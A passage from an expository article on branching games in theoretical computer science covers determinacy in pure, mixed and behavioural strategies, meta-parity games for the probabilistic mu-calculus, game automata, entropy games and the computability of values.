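Adam will choose 00 or 11, whichever is worse for her, so her value is the largest possible minimum of p₁p₂ and (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Multiply the two numbers together and rearrange the factors:

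p₁p₂ × (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) ≤ 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16

The bound holds because p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, its value at p = 1/2. If both numbers were above 1/4, their product would be above 1/16, so at least one of them is 1/4 or less. Fair coins make both exactly 1/4, so Eve's behavioural value is 1/4.

**Adam's behavioural strategies.** Let q₃ and q₄ be the probabilities that x₃ and x₄ are 0. If Eve replies with 00, she loses only to 11, so she wins with probability 1 − (1 − q₃)(1 − q₄). If she replies with 11, she loses only to 00 and wins with probability 1 − q₃q₄. The replies 01 and 10 lose to both 00 and 11, so they are never better. Eve's best reply therefore gives her

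1 − min(q₃q₄, (1 − q₃)(1 − q₄))

The minimum is the same expression as before and is at most 1/4. Adam's behavioural value is 3/4, and he too reaches it with fair coins.

If both players toss fair coins, Eve wins with probability 5/8, because Adam's bits differ with probability 1/2 and all four bits agree with probability 1/8. If Adam keeps tossing coins, Eve can raise her probability of winning to 3/4 by always playing 00. If Eve keeps tossing coins, Adam can lower it to 1/4 in the same way. Whichever player must commit to a behavioural strategy first is at a disadvantage. Przybyłko and Skrzypczak use this game to prove that branching games need not be determined in behavioural strategies, even if the objective is both open and closed. The failure doesn't depend on infinite play, because every bit is at a fixed depth in the tree and so a few moves in each thread always decide the winner.

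Under both the optimal mixed strategy and the behavioural strategy of tossing a fair coin for each bit, x₁ is 0 half the time and so is x₂. The mixed strategy always makes the two bits equal, but under the behavioural strategy they differ half the time, and Eve then loses if Adam plays 00 or 11. In Mio's picture of the chess player and the deputies, a behavioural strategy means that each deputy tosses their own coin. Under the mixed strategy, the chess player tosses one coin at home and sends all the deputies the same instructions, which coordinate their moves without any deputy needing to see another's board.

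Eve needs this coordination only because Adam can learn her strategy but not the result of her toss. Drawing a plan at random in advance raises what she can guarantee from 1/4 to 1/2. She cannot guarantee more, because no plan can make her bits depend on Adam's. If she knew his bits before choosing her own, she would win every time.

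## Does randomising always give these games a value?

Mixed strategies close the gap between the two players' values in the four-thread game, but not in a small game that Przybyłko and Skrzypczak describe as folklore. In that game, Eve and Adam each secretly pick a natural number or infinity. Eve wins if her pick e is finite and Adam's pick a is either infinite or no larger than e. Eve always loses if she picks infinity, and Adam wins with infinity only if Eve picks it too, so each of them wants a finite number, and the larger the better.

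Suppose Eve commits to a mixed strategy that picks each finite number i with probability Pᵢ. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so for any ε > 0, however small, there is a number N with

P_N + P_{N+1} + P_{N+2} + … < ε

Eve wins only if her number is finite and at least as large as Adam's. Adam knows her probability distribution before he picks, so for any ε > 0 he can choose a number N large enough that she wins with probability less than ε. Her mixed value is therefore 0. For example, if she picks 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/8 and so on, Adam can pick 10 and leave her a 1/1024 chance of winning. If she shifts her probability towards larger numbers, Adam can pick a larger number too.

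Adam does no better when he commits first. For any mixed strategy of his and any ε > 0, there is a number N such that he picks a finite number above N with probability less than ε. Eve can pick N and lose with probability less than ε, so Adam's mixed value is 1. His pure and behavioural values cannot be lower than 1, and Eve's cannot be higher than 0, so randomising helps neither player. A coin toss can protect a player who has two options, but neither player here can draw from all the natural numbers with equal probability.

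### One pair of threads for each number

Mio turned a close relative of this game, in which Eve needs the strictly larger number, into a branching game in two ways. One uses vertices with infinitely many successors. The other uses a finite board, with a loop counter for each player in a separate thread. The objective of this second version is not regular, because it compares the lengths of two threads. When the play splits, a tree automaton assigns a state to each thread and then checks the threads separately. An automaton for this objective would have to accept every play in which Eve picks n + 1 and Adam picks n. There are infinitely many of these plays but only finitely many pairs of states, so it would accept two of them using the same pair, say for n and for some larger m. It would then also accept the play in which Eve picks n + 1 and Adam picks m, which Eve loses.

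Przybyłko and Skrzypczak found an encoding with a finite board and a regular objective. In it, the players answer a yes-or-no question for every number. With different names, the board is as follows:

| Vertex | Who moves | Where the play can go |
|---|---|---|
| Again | nobody (branching) | both back to Again and on to Pair |
| Pair | nobody (branching) | both to Eve's question and to Adam's question |
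| Eve's question | Eve | Yes or No |
| Adam's question | Adam | Yes or No |

Nothing more happens after an answer. One thread returns to Again forever, and a new Pair splits off from it at every step. We number the pairs 0, 1, 2 and so on. Eve's number is the number of the first pair where she answers Yes, or infinity if she never does. Adam's number is defined the same way.

At each question, the player's own history shows only which pair the question belongs to. A pure strategy is therefore an infinite list of answers, which fixes the player's number before the game begins. A mixed strategy is a distribution over such lists, so it gives a distribution over numbers and infinity, and every such distribution arises in this way. The mixed values therefore remain 0 for Eve and 1 for Adam.

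The objective is regular because the two answers for the same number are now next to each other in the tree. An automaton can follow the endless path through Again and remember only whose Yes came first. If Adam's came first, or both came at the same pair, Eve must answer Yes somewhere to win. If Eve's came first, she wins only if Adam never answers Yes. Przybyłko later used the same board for the version in which Eve needs the strictly larger number, and pointed out that each player wants to delay the first Yes but loses by delaying it forever.

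### Open and closed sets of trees

Martin's theorem of 1975 covers every Borel objective in games with perfect information, but a branching game can lack a mixed value even when its objective is quite simple.

A set of branching plays is open if every play in it has a finite top part (all the threads down to some depth) that guarantees the play belongs to the set. For example, "some token reaches Home" is open. A set is closed if its complement is open, which means that every play outside the set has a finite top part that rules it out. For example, "no token ever reaches Ditch" is closed. The objective of the four-thread game is both open and closed.

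The objective of the number-picking game is neither open nor closed. If Eve answers Yes at pair 3 and Adam never does, she wins, but her win is not certain at any depth, because Adam might still answer Yes further down. If Adam answers Yes at pair 0 and Eve never does, she loses, but her loss is never certain, because she might still answer Yes. Let U be the set of plays in which Eve answers Yes somewhere, and V the set of plays in which Adam's first Yes comes at a later pair than Eve's. Both sets are open, and Eve wins exactly the plays that are in U but not in V. A difference of two open sets is only one step above open and closed sets in the usual hierarchy.

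### Why closed objectives have a mixed value

Below that step, every branching game has a mixed value. Przybyłko and Skrzypczak prove this for closed objectives, whether or not Nature has moves and whether or not the objective is regular. The result for open objectives follows by exchanging the players, since Adam's objective is then closed. The proof requires each vertex to have finitely many successors, and on their boards each has two.

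The argument begins with the sets of pure strategies. Call two strategies close if they agree on all histories up to some great length. There are finitely many histories up to any length, and at most two moves at each. Any infinite sequence of strategies therefore contains infinitely many that agree up to length 1, among these infinitely many that agree up to length 2, and so on. Taking one strategy from each stage gives a subsequence that converges. Its limit is also a strategy, because any breach of the rules would occur at some finite length. The strategy sets are therefore compact, meaning that every sequence in a set has a subsequence that converges within it. In the number-picking game, the strategies "first Yes at pair n" converge to "never Yes" as n grows, so the option of infinity cannot be excluded on a finite board.

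The next step concerns the probability p(σ, τ) that Eve wins. It is upper semicontinuous if, whenever strategies σₙ converge to σ and τₙ to τ,

lim sup p(σₙ, τₙ) ≤ p(σ, τ)

In other words, Eve's chances may jump up in the limit but cannot drop. To see that a closed objective has this property, let C_d be the set of plays whose top d levels do not yet rule out a win for Eve. These sets shrink as d grows, and because the objective is closed, the plays that belong to all of them are exactly the ones she wins. So for any δ > 0, there is a depth d where C_d has probability below p(σ, τ) + δ under σ and τ. Strategies close enough to σ and τ make the same moves down to that depth, so they give C_d the same probability, and Eve's probability of winning is at most that. Przybyłko and Skrzypczak get the same result from a lemma in Mio's thesis that the probability measure on plays varies continuously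 with the strategies.

Irving Glicksberg's minimax theorem of 1950 completes the proof. If A and B are compact metrisable spaces and f is an upper semicontinuous function on pairs from A and B, then

sup_μ inf_ν ∫∫ f dμ dν = inf_ν sup_μ ∫∫ f dμ dν

where μ and ν range over the probability distributions on A and B. Let A and B be the two players' sets of pure strategies and let f be p. The left side is then Eve's mixed value and the right side is Adam's.

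We can see why the theorem holds for branching games by cutting the game off at depth d and letting Eve win if the play is in C_d. Only finitely many strategies then differ in ways that affect who wins, so John von Neumann's minimax theorem for finite games gives a mixed value v_d. As d grows, C_d shrinks and v_d falls towards a limit v. Eve wins the real game only if she wins every cut-off game, so Adam can hold her to v_d for each d, and his mixed value is at most v. For each d, Eve has a mixed strategy that keeps the play in C_d, and therefore in the larger sets C_k with k < d, with probability at least v. Mixed strategies form a compact space too, so a subsequence of these strategies converges to a limit μ. Whether a play is in C_k depends only on the moves down to depth k, so μ also keeps the play in C_k with probability at least v, for every k. Because the sets are nested, μ keeps the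 play in all of them at once with probability at least v against any strategy of Adam's, so Eve wins with at least that probability.

In the number-picking game, Eve's payoff can jump down or up in the limit. If Adam never answers Yes and Eve first does so at pair n, she wins for every n but loses in the limit, when she never answers Yes. If Eve answers Yes at pair 5 and Adam first does so at a later pair n, she loses for every such n but wins in the limit, when Adam never answers Yes. So neither Glicksberg's theorem nor its counterpart for open objectives applies. The argument with cut-off games also fails, because a play in which Eve always answers No stays in every C_d, but she loses it.

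Compactness of the strategy space matters just as much. In Mio's version with infinitely many successors, the result is known after each player moves once, so the objective is both open and closed. But the lower and upper mixed values are 0 and 1, so the game has no value even with randomising. The strategy space is not compact because the strategies "pick n" have no limit as n grows.

### Games in which the players see each round

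Many Blackwell games have a mixed value even though their objectives are neither open nor closed. In each round of a Blackwell game, Eve and Adam simultaneously choose moves from finite sets, then see each other's choice. They play infinitely many rounds, as in endless rock-paper-scissors. The objective is a set of infinite sequences of pairs of moves.

David Blackwell proved in 1969 that such a game has a mixed value if the objective is a countable intersection of open sets. Marco Vervoort extended the result one level up the Borel hierarchy in 1996, and Martin proved it for all Borel objectives in 1998. Martin based his proof on his 1975 theorem about games of perfect information. According to Mio, the method uses an infinite sequence of one-round games. Each has optimal mixed strategies by von Neumann's theorem, and combining these strategies gives one for the whole game that is as close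 to optimal as one likes. The move sets have to be finite, since otherwise the players could pick their numbers in the opening round.

Adam wins the number-picking game for certain if he and Eve answer Yes or No simultaneously for pair 0, see both answers, go on to pair 1, and so on, with the same objective as before. He answers No until Eve has answered Yes, and then answers Yes in the next round, which makes his number finite and larger than hers. If she never answers Yes, she loses anyway. Adam can't use this strategy in the branching game because he cannot tell when she has answered Yes.

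Martin's method depends on rounds after which both players know the same history, and a general branching game has no such rounds. Przybyłko observes that we cannot convert every branching game with a regular objective into a Blackwell game with finite move sets, a Borel objective and the same mixed values. If we could, Martin's theorem would imply that the number-picking game has a value, which it does not.

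Mio's translation goes in the opposite direction, from Blackwell games to branching games. Every round begins at a branching vertex, where the game splits into a main thread and a side thread. In the main thread, Eve makes a move x, Adam replies with a move y, and the token returns to the branching vertex for the next round. In the side thread, Adam makes a move y′ and the thread ends. Adam sees x before he chooses y, but he sees only the earlier rounds when he chooses y′. Eve wins the whole game if y and y′ differ in any round. If they never differ, the winner is whoever wins the Blackwell game with the moves of the main thread. For example, if Adam's strategy plays scissors in the side thread, he loses the whole game if he answers Eve's rock with paper in the main thread, even though paper beats rock. His reply can't safely depend on x, so both players in effect choose their moves knowing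 all earlier rounds but not each other's move in the current one.

Adam loses nothing by keeping the two moves equal. Mio takes any strategy of Adam's and changes each reply in the main thread to match the move in the side thread. If the original strategy produced a mismatch against a given strategy of Eve's, Adam had already lost, so the change cannot hurt him. If it produced no mismatch, the play stays the same. Adam's strategies without mismatches correspond one to one to his strategies in the Blackwell game, and Eve's strategies correspond to hers. The lower and upper mixed values are therefore the same in both games, and if the objective is Borel, the lower value equals the upper value by Martin's theorem.

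### Winning with probability 1

Mio also used branching games to restate a question about stochastic games with one token. Such a game has a value in pure strategies if its objective is Borel, but even when that value is 1, Eve may have strategies that guarantee winning with probability 0.9, 0.99 and so on, and none that guarantees probability 1. Adam can then answer each of her strategies with one that keeps her probability of winning below 1, but he may have no single strategy that does so against all of them.

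A game is qualitatively determined if this cannot happen at 1 or at 0. At 1, either Eve has one strategy that wins with probability 1 against every reply, or Adam has one that keeps her probability of winning below 1 against every reply. At 0, either Eve has a strategy that always gives her a positive probability of winning, or Adam has one that always holds it to 0. When Mio wrote in 2012, researchers had proved qualitative determinacy for reaching a target on infinite boards where every vertex has finitely many successors. It was still open for boards with infinitely many successors at a vertex, and for parity objectives.

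The restatement turns all of Nature's vertices into branching vertices. The play now follows every successor instead of the one Nature would have picked, so each possible run of the old game becomes a branch of one tree. The players' strategies do not change, because they were already functions of the token's path. Eve's new objective is the set of trees in which the old objective has probability 1. She has a winning strategy in the new game exactly when she can win the old one with probability 1, and Adam has one exactly when he can keep her probability of winning below 1. The restatement therefore turns a question about probabilities into one about pure determinacy in a game with no random moves.

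If the beginning of a play never affects who wins the old game, the new objective has the following property. When Eve wins a tree, she still wins after some of its subtrees are replaced, provided that each replaced subtree that was winning for her is exchanged for another winning one. Mio calls objectives with this property subtree-monotone and asks whether every branching game with a subtree-monotone Borel objective is determined in pure strategies. The thesis leaves this open, but proves that a positive answer would establish qualitative determinacy for all Borel objectives that ignore the beginning of a play, including parity objectives.

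### Objectives about single branches

Przybyłko and Skrzypczak suspected in 2016 that some branching games have no mixed value because their objectives can check, at any depth, whether different threads fit together. They therefore looked at objectives that test only one branch at a time. The basic condition is "some branch of the play belongs to K", where K is a regular set of infinite words, and an objective may combine finitely many such conditions with "and", "or" and "not". One such objective is "some token reaches Home and no token reaches Ditch". They conjectured that every branching game with such an objective has a mixed value.

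The conjecture cannot extend to behavioural strategies. They fail in the four-thread game, whose objective is of this kind because each bit appears on a separate branch.

The number-picking game is not a counterexample, because no combination of such conditions can express its objective. Suppose that each player answers Yes exactly once, at a pair far down the tree. When a depth is large, a finite automaton reading a single branch can at best track its remainder after division by some fixed number. Finitely many automata have a common period, so we can change the winner by moving Eve's Yes from before Adam's to after it, by a multiple of that period, without changing the result of any test on a single branch.

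## For which objectives are deterministic strategies enough?

In all the earlier games without a pure value, the right move in one thread depends on a move in another that the player cannot see, as in matching pennies. If an objective never creates such a dependence, players have no reason to randomise. The objectives for which Mio invented branching games never create one. They come from a logic for systems that combine choice and chance.

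### A second kind of "and"

In the probabilistic modal μ-calculus, a formula has a number between 0 and 1 at every state of a system, which stands for the probability that the property holds there. "F or G" has the larger of the two formulas' numbers, and "F and G" has the smaller. These rules reflect the choices in a game with one token, where Eve picks the half of an "or" that she wants to defend, Adam picks the half of an "and" that he wants to attack, and Nature makes the system's random steps. The value of this game equals the formula's number. Morgan and McIver proved this for finite systems, and Mio's *On the Equivalence of Game and Denotational Semantics for the Probabilistic µ-Calculus* (2012) extended the proof to infinite ones.

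If F and G each have the value 1/2, "F and G" has the value 1/2 too, because Adam attacks only one of them. But someone checking a system may want the probability that two independent tests both succeed, which is 1/4. Mio therefore added two operations to the logic. If F has the value x and G the value y, then

product: F · G has the value xy

coproduct: F ⊙ G has the value 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) = x + y − xy

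At a product or coproduct of F and G, the play splits into a subgame for F and a subgame for G. Eve has to win both subgames of a product and at least one subgame of a coproduct. If each subgame has value 1/2, the product has value 1/4 and the coproduct has value 3/4. Mio rewrites F · F as F · (F or F), which has the same value, so that the branching vertex has two different successors.

Mio's first example uses a system in which one step is always possible, but leads with probability 1/2 to a state where the system is stuck. Let F be the formula "two steps in a row are possible", which has the value 1/2. The formula H = μX.(F ⊙ X) stands for the least solution of the equation X = F ⊙ X. In numbers, the equation is

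x = 1/2 + x − x/2

and its only solution is x = 1. We can also reach it by starting from 0 and applying the right side repeatedly, which gives 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. The game for H has the same shape as the one with the vertex Again: one thread keeps returning and splitting, and each new thread is an attempt at F. Eve has to win at least one attempt, which she does with probability 1.

Any positive value λ of F gives the same result as 1/2, because the equation x = λ + x − λx simplifies to λ(1 − x) = 0. If λ is 0, every number solves the equation and the least solution is 0. The formula H therefore returns 1 if F has a positive probability and 0 if it does not. Its counterpart νX.(F · X), where ν stands for the greatest solution, requires Eve to win every attempt. It returns 1 if F has probability 1 and 0 otherwise. For example, it returns 0 if F has value 0.99, because 0.99ⁿ shrinks to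 0 as n grows.

The logic without the product cannot express these tests, because on finite systems the value of each of its formulas varies continuously with the values of the parts, and the tests are discontinuous. With the tests, the logic covers the part of PCTL, a widely used logic for probabilistic programs, that only checks whether probabilities are 0 or 1.

The position of a test in a formula can change the formula's value. Take a system with a single working state, whose only step returns to that state with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves the system stuck. In this system, "there is an endless series of steps, each with positive probability" has the value 1, while "an endless series of steps has positive probability" has the value 0. Mio added another pair of operations in the thesis, min(1, x + y) and max(0, x + y − 1), to cover all of PCTL, including thresholds such as 1/3.

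### The finished tree as a second game

"Win both" and "win at least one" are clear enough when the play splits finitely often. But an endless thread can pass through infinitely many products and coproducts in any order, and then neither rule determines who has won. Mio solves this by treating the finished branching play as the board of another game. In *The Ackermann Award 2013*, the citation for the prize that Mio's thesis won, Dawar, Henzinger and Niwiński (2013) call this an "unexpected twist".

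A meta-parity game is a branching game in which every vertex has a priority and every branching vertex has an owner, Eve for a coproduct and Adam for a product. The players first play the branching game, which Mio calls the outer game, and produce a tree. They then play an inner game by moving one token through this tree from the root. At a branching vertex, its owner chooses which thread the token follows. Everywhere else the token has only one way to go, because the tree already fixes the moves. The parity condition decides the winner if the thread is infinite, and the label of the terminal state decides it if the thread ends. Eve wins the outer game if she has a winning strategy in the inner one.

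The inner game has perfect information, since both players see the whole tree, so one of them always has a winning strategy.

In the game for H, Eve owns every branching vertex. The thread that keeps returning has an odd priority, so she loses the inner game if she follows it forever. To win, she has to leave it for an attempt that she has won, so she wins exactly when such an attempt exists. For νX.(F · X), Adam owns the branching vertices and the returning thread has an even priority, so to win he has to leave it for an attempt that Eve has lost.

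On the board with East and West, the inner game gives the objective "at least one token at Home" if Eve owns Split and "both tokens at Home" if Adam owns it. No choice of owner and labels can give matching pennies, because turning a losing subtree into a winning one never hurts Eve. She wins at a coproduct if some subtree is winning for her, and at a product if all of them are. But in matching pennies, moving the East token from Ditch to Home helps her if the West token is at Home and hurts her if it is in Ditch.

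### Why both players can commit first

For a meta-parity game, Mio proves that Eve's value and Adam's value, both for pure strategies, satisfy the same equations:

| Vertex | Value at the vertex |
|---|---|
| Eve's | the largest value among the successors (or their supremum) |
| Adam's | the smallest value among the successors (or their infimum) |
| Nature's | the average of the successors' values, weighted by probability |
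| Branching, owned by Eve | the coproduct of the successors' values |
| Branching, owned by Adam | the product of the successors' values |

The lines for branching vertices show why the players don't need information about other threads. Suppose Eve can guarantee winning one subgame of a coproduct with probability x and the other with probability y. If she plays the two strategies side by side, she loses both subgames with probability at most (1 − x)(1 − y), because the threads are independent. To do well overall, she only has to do as well as possible in each subgame.

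The equations for a board with loops can have many solutions, as x = x does when λ is 0, so the equations alone do not prove that the two values are equal. Mio therefore proves by induction on the structure of the formula that both values equal the formula's number.

The hard case is a formula μX.G, whose number is by definition the least solution of X = G. Eve's value also solves this equation, so it is at least the least solution, and Adam's value is at least Eve's. It remains to prove that for every ε > 0 Adam has a pure strategy that holds Eve to at most the least solution plus ε.

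To build the strategy, Mio cuts the game wherever a thread returns to X. Such a thread now ends at once in a lottery, which Eve wins with a probability equal to the least solution at that state. The shortened game belongs to the smaller formula G, so the induction hypothesis gives Adam a strategy within ε/2 of the best possible. In the full game, he follows this strategy until the thread returns to X, then starts again with a smaller margin of error.

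Because infinitely many threads may return to X, the margins can't all be the same size. In a coproduct of infinitely many attempts that Eve has no chance of winning, giving her an extra 0.001 in each would raise her chance of winning at least one from 0 to 1. Mio numbers all finite histories from 0 and sets the margin after history n to ε/2 divided by 2^(2ⁿ + 1), so the divisors begin 4, 8, 32, 512. Adam can work out the margin in each thread from the number of that thread's history. Different threads have different histories, so no two use the same margin, and the total effect of the errors stays below ε.

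Mio then proves that this strategy works against every strategy of Eve's. The proof sorts the trees that Eve wins into stages. A tree enters at a given stage if Eve can win the inner game on it when only subtrees from earlier stages count as wins at a return to X. The stages are numbered by the countable ordinals, which continue the counting numbers beyond infinity with ω, ω + 1 and so on. Finitely many stages are not enough because Adam may be able to choose among infinitely many threads, one of which needs one more return, another two more, and so on without limit. Mio shows stage by stage that Adam's strategy keeps the probability of the trees admitted so far within the bound. The case of νX.G follows by exchanging the players.

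Meta-parity games are therefore determined in pure strategies, and their value is the formula's number, although the players may have no best strategy.

### An extra axiom, and how it became unnecessary

Mio's proof relies on two facts about probability that do not follow in general from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.

One is that Eve's objective has a probability at all. The objective is "there is a strategy of Eve's in the inner game that beats every strategy of Adam's", which quantifies over two infinite objects, one after the other. ZFC guarantees that a set has a probability if its definition needs only one such quantifier in front of a Borel condition. It does not guarantee this for every set whose definition needs two, even if, as here, the complement has a definition of the same form. A different definition cannot always avoid the problem, since Mio's thesis contains a finite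 board whose objective has no simpler form.

The other fact concerns the last step of the determinacy proof, which passes from the stages to their union. For a growing sequence of sets indexed by the natural numbers, the probability of the union is the limit of the probabilities. This can fail for a sequence with uncountably many stages, like the one in the proof. For example, if the continuum hypothesis is true, the numbers between 0 and 1 can be listed along the countable ordinals. The numbers listed up to any given stage form a countable set, which has probability 0 under the uniform distribution, but the union of these sets is the whole interval, which has probability 1.

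Mio assumed Martin's Axiom at the first uncountable cardinal, which supplies both facts and implies that the continuum hypothesis is false. The axiom is consistent with ZFC, so the determinacy theorem was at least consistent with ZFC. Assuming instead that certain infinite games are determined would guarantee that the objective has a probability but would not justify the passage to the union. Mio knew of no other result in theoretical computer science whose original proof went beyond ZFC, and thought that removing the axiom would be challenging.

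In 2014, Gogacz, Michalewski, Mio and Skrzypczak showed that Mio's theorem needs no assumption beyond ZFC. They connected the objectives of meta-parity games with a class of sets that Kolmogorov introduced in the 1920s as a foundation for measure theory, and proved in ZFC that these objectives always have a probability. In their setting, the probabilities of the stages also converge to the probability of the union, which is not true for arbitrary sets if the continuum hypothesis holds.

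### Automata with one state at each node

Meta-parity games attach the owners and priorities of the inner game to the board. Przybyłko starts instead with an arbitrary board and asks which automata can define the objective without destroying pure determinacy. The answer in the 2014 paper is the class of game automata. At each node of the tree, the current state and the label determine one of four instructions:

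- go to the left child in state p
- go to the right child in state r
- let Eve choose between the left child in state p and the right child in state r
- let Adam choose between the left child in state p and the right child in state r

The automaton accepts the tree if Eve wins the resulting parity game. The players may choose which child to move to, but not the automaton's state there. The state at a node therefore depends only on the labels on the path to that node and the turns along it.

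A game automaton can easily handle "Some token reaches Home" by letting Eve keep choosing a child until she finds the label. "Exactly one token reaches Home" does not fit the form of a game automaton, because an automaton for it would let Eve claim at Split either that Home occurs on the left and not on the right, or the reverse. Each child could then receive two different states, depending on her claim.

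Przybyłko proves that a branching game is determined in pure strategies if it has no random moves and its objective has a game automaton. The proof turns the branching game into an ordinary parity game by merging its two phases. In the original game, Eve and Adam first build a tree and then move a token down it to decide whether the automaton accepts the tree. In the parity game, a single token moves over the board while the automaton reads its path.

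A position in the merged game consists of the current vertex, the current state, and a mark showing whether the game is still open or which player has won. With n vertices and k states, there are at most 3nk positions. At a branching vertex, the automaton's instruction determines which player chooses the thread that the token follows. The token never visits the other threads, so a strategy for the merged game uses only the history of one thread, as a branching game requires.

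Merging the phases generally changes the game, because a player must make some choices before the tree is complete rather than after seeing all of it. An example is the objective "exactly one token at Home" on the board where Eve owns East and Adam owns West. In the merged game, Eve must make her claim at Split. If she claims that Home will occur at East only, Adam follows the thread to West and moves to Home. If she claims West only, he moves to Ditch there. Adam wins the merged game, but he has no winning strategy in the branching game, because whichever move he commits to at West, Eve can make the opposite one at East.

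A similar danger seems to arise with game automata when a vertex belongs to Eve and the automaton's instruction lets Adam choose a child. Eve decides which way the thread goes on the board, and Adam decides which child the automaton examines. If each had to choose without seeing the other's choice, they would be playing matching pennies.

If Eve goes left, the right subtree is blank, with the label ♭ at every node. The automaton's state at the right child is already fixed, so the players know whether it would accept a blank tree from there. If it would reject one, Adam sends the automaton to the right and wins at once. Otherwise, going right would lose him the game, so he follows Eve to the left. Eve's move therefore determines Adam's. The same reasoning applies with the roles exchanged when Adam owns the vertex and Eve chooses the child, and when one player makes both choices, there is no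 opponent's choice to guess. The players therefore never have to choose at the same point without knowing each other's choice, so the merged game has perfect information.

Constructing the merged game requires knowing from which states the automaton accepts a blank tree, which means solving a parity game for each state. Przybyłko avoids solving these games during the construction by having the players settle the question during play. Whenever the answer matters, one player states it and the other either agrees or challenges the claim. A challenge leads to a parity game on the blank tree that decides who was right. With this change, a computer can construct the merged game in polynomial time.

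The merged game is an ordinary parity game, so one player has a winning strategy, and that player can use it in the branching game too. Przybyłko returns to these objectives in the 2018 thesis with a reduction to meta-parity games. Mio's theorem also covers meta-parity games with random moves.

### How hard it is to find the winner

Finding the winner of a branching game with a game automaton reduces to solving a parity game of polynomial size. It is also at least as hard as solving parity games, which are branching games without branching vertices. Przybyłko uses the reduction to show that the problem is in both UP and co-UP, as Jurdziński proved for parity games in 1998. A problem is in UP if a fast check accepts exactly one certificate when the answer is "yes" and none when it is "no". For co-UP, "yes" and "no" are swapped. Problems in both classes are unlikely to be among the hardest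 in NP, but this result does not give a fast algorithm.

Faster algorithms for parity games have appeared since Przybyłko wrote. A 2017 algorithm solves a game with n vertices and d priorities in on the order of n^(log d + 6) steps, which is only slightly more than polynomial. Van der Heijden (2025), in *Attractors Is All You Need*, presents an algorithm that takes on the order of n²(n + m) steps, where m is the number of edges. That would make both parity games and branching games with game automata solvable in polynomial time. The result had not displaced the older classification by October 2026, when *Lasso Games* (2026) still described parity games as lying in both NP and coNP. Arbitrary regular objectives need much more time, even for pure strategies.

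### Objectives that break pure determinacy

Przybyłko also gives a simple sign that an objective can destroy pure determinacy. Fix everything in a finished play except the two subtrees below one node. Suppose that there are two candidates for the left subtree, A and A′, and two for the right, B and B′, all four of them different, with these results:

| | Right subtree B | Right subtree B′ |
|---|---|---|
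| Left subtree A | Eve wins | Adam wins |
| Left subtree A′ | Adam wins | Eve wins |

Przybyłko then constructs a board on which Eve chooses between A and A′ while Adam chooses between B and B′ in the other thread. This is matching pennies, so neither player has a winning pure strategy. The choices add nodes to the tree. Przybyłko labels these nodes # and deletes them before checking the objective.

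For "exactly one token at Home", the results fit the table if A and A′ are the threads from East to Home and from East to Ditch, and B and B′ are those from West to Ditch and from West to Home. The objective "at least one token at Home" never produces such a table. If Eve wins with A and B but loses with A′ and B, then Home must occur in A, so she also wins with A and B′, where the table has Adam winning.

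The criterion guarantees only that pure determinacy fails on some board. For example, the game with "exactly one" is determined if Eve owns both East and West, like every game with only one active player. Przybyłko presents the criterion and the theorem about game automata as first steps towards describing exactly which regular objectives guarantee pure determinacy.

### When the payoff counts the threads

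Pure strategies can also be enough when the players compete over a numerical payoff rather than a win. Asarin, Cervelle and colleagues introduced entropy games in 2015, with players called Despot, Tribune and the People. Despot and Tribune choose moves, and the payoff measures how quickly the number of possible behaviours of the People grows. If we follow all the People's options at once, their choices become branching vertices and each possible behaviour becomes a thread. Tribune, in Eve's role, tries to maximise the growth rate of the number of threads, and Despot, in Adam's, tries to minimise it.

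In a small example, a branching vertex P has one edge back to itself and one to Q. Adam owns Q, from which he can return to P directly or through another vertex, R. If he always returns directly, the number of threads after each step is 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, growing in the long run by a factor of about 1.62 per step. If he always takes the detour, the numbers are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, and the long-run factor is about 1.47. Adam should therefore take the detour every time, whatever happens in the other threads.

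The reason is again that the subgames do not interfere with one another. Let N(v, n) be the number of threads after n steps from a vertex v when both players play as well as possible for that length of time. Then N(v, n) is

- the largest N(w, n − 1) among the successors w, if v belongs to Eve
- the smallest N(w, n − 1) among the successors w, if v belongs to Adam
- the sum of N(w, n − 1) over all successors w, if v is a branching vertex

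A sum increases whenever one of its parts increases, so each player does best overall by doing best in every subgame separately. The long-run growth rate needs a further argument, because the best moves for n steps may change with n. Asarin and colleagues proved that entropy games are determined and that both players have optimal strategies that are pure and positional. They also showed that the problem of comparing the value with a given threshold is in NP and coNP.

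Entropy games are a special case of games in which the players take turns choosing whole matrices from finite lists, and the payoff is the growth rate of the product. In the more general games, one matrix sets the moves at all the vertices at once, so a player may be unable to combine the best move at one vertex with the best move at another. No algorithm can solve the more general games in general. In an entropy game, the player chooses each row of the matrix separately, just as a player in a branching game chooses the move in each thread.

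Akian, Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Guillaud showed in 2017 that entropy games are stochastic games in which the players compete over a long-run average payoff. Their method solves entropy games in polynomial time if the number of Despot's vertices is fixed.

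## Can the winner or the value be computed?

For objectives with a game automaton, finding the winner is about as hard as solving a parity game. For regular objectives in general, whether the winner or the value can be computed depends on who moves and whether the players may randomise. From here on, the board is finite, Nature's probabilities are fractions, and the input is the board and a tree automaton that recognises the plays Eve wins. Przybyłko and Skrzypczak ask whether a given one of the six values is above 1/2. Computing the value exactly would answer this question, so if no algorithm can answer it, none can compute the value.

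### An automaton that accepts the winning strategies

Suppose first that Nature owns no vertices and the players use pure strategies. Eve's value is then 1 if she has a winning strategy and 0 if she has none. A computer cannot try all her strategies, because there are usually infinitely many. But each of them is also a tree, so a tree automaton can read it. Przybyłko showed in 2014 how to build an automaton that accepts exactly Eve's winning strategies:

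1. Construct a nondeterministic automaton B for the plays that Eve loses.
2. Construct an automaton that reads a strategy of Eve's and makes two guesses as it goes down the tree: which branch Adam removes at each of his nodes, and which transition B takes. Its state is a pair, made up of B's state and the current vertex of the board (or a blank below a removed branch). It accepts if some series of guesses leads B to accept the remaining tree, which means that Adam has a reply that beats the strategy.
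3. Take the complement of this automaton, and keep only the trees that are valid strategies.
4. Test whether the resulting automaton accepts any tree at all.

Suppose Eve owns East, Adam owns West, and Eve wins if exactly one token ends at Home. Her strategy "Home at East" is a tree that contains both of Adam's moves at West. The automaton of step 2 guesses that he removes the branch to Ditch. Both tokens then end at Home, so the automaton accepts the strategy as a losing one. It also accepts "Ditch at East" by guessing that he removes the branch to Home, which leaves no token there. No strategy remains after step 3, so Eve has no winning strategy.

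The guess about Adam's move in one thread may depend on what Eve's strategy does in another, even though Adam cannot see that other thread during play. This is correct because a winning strategy must beat every reply, including one that Adam chooses knowing Eve's whole strategy.

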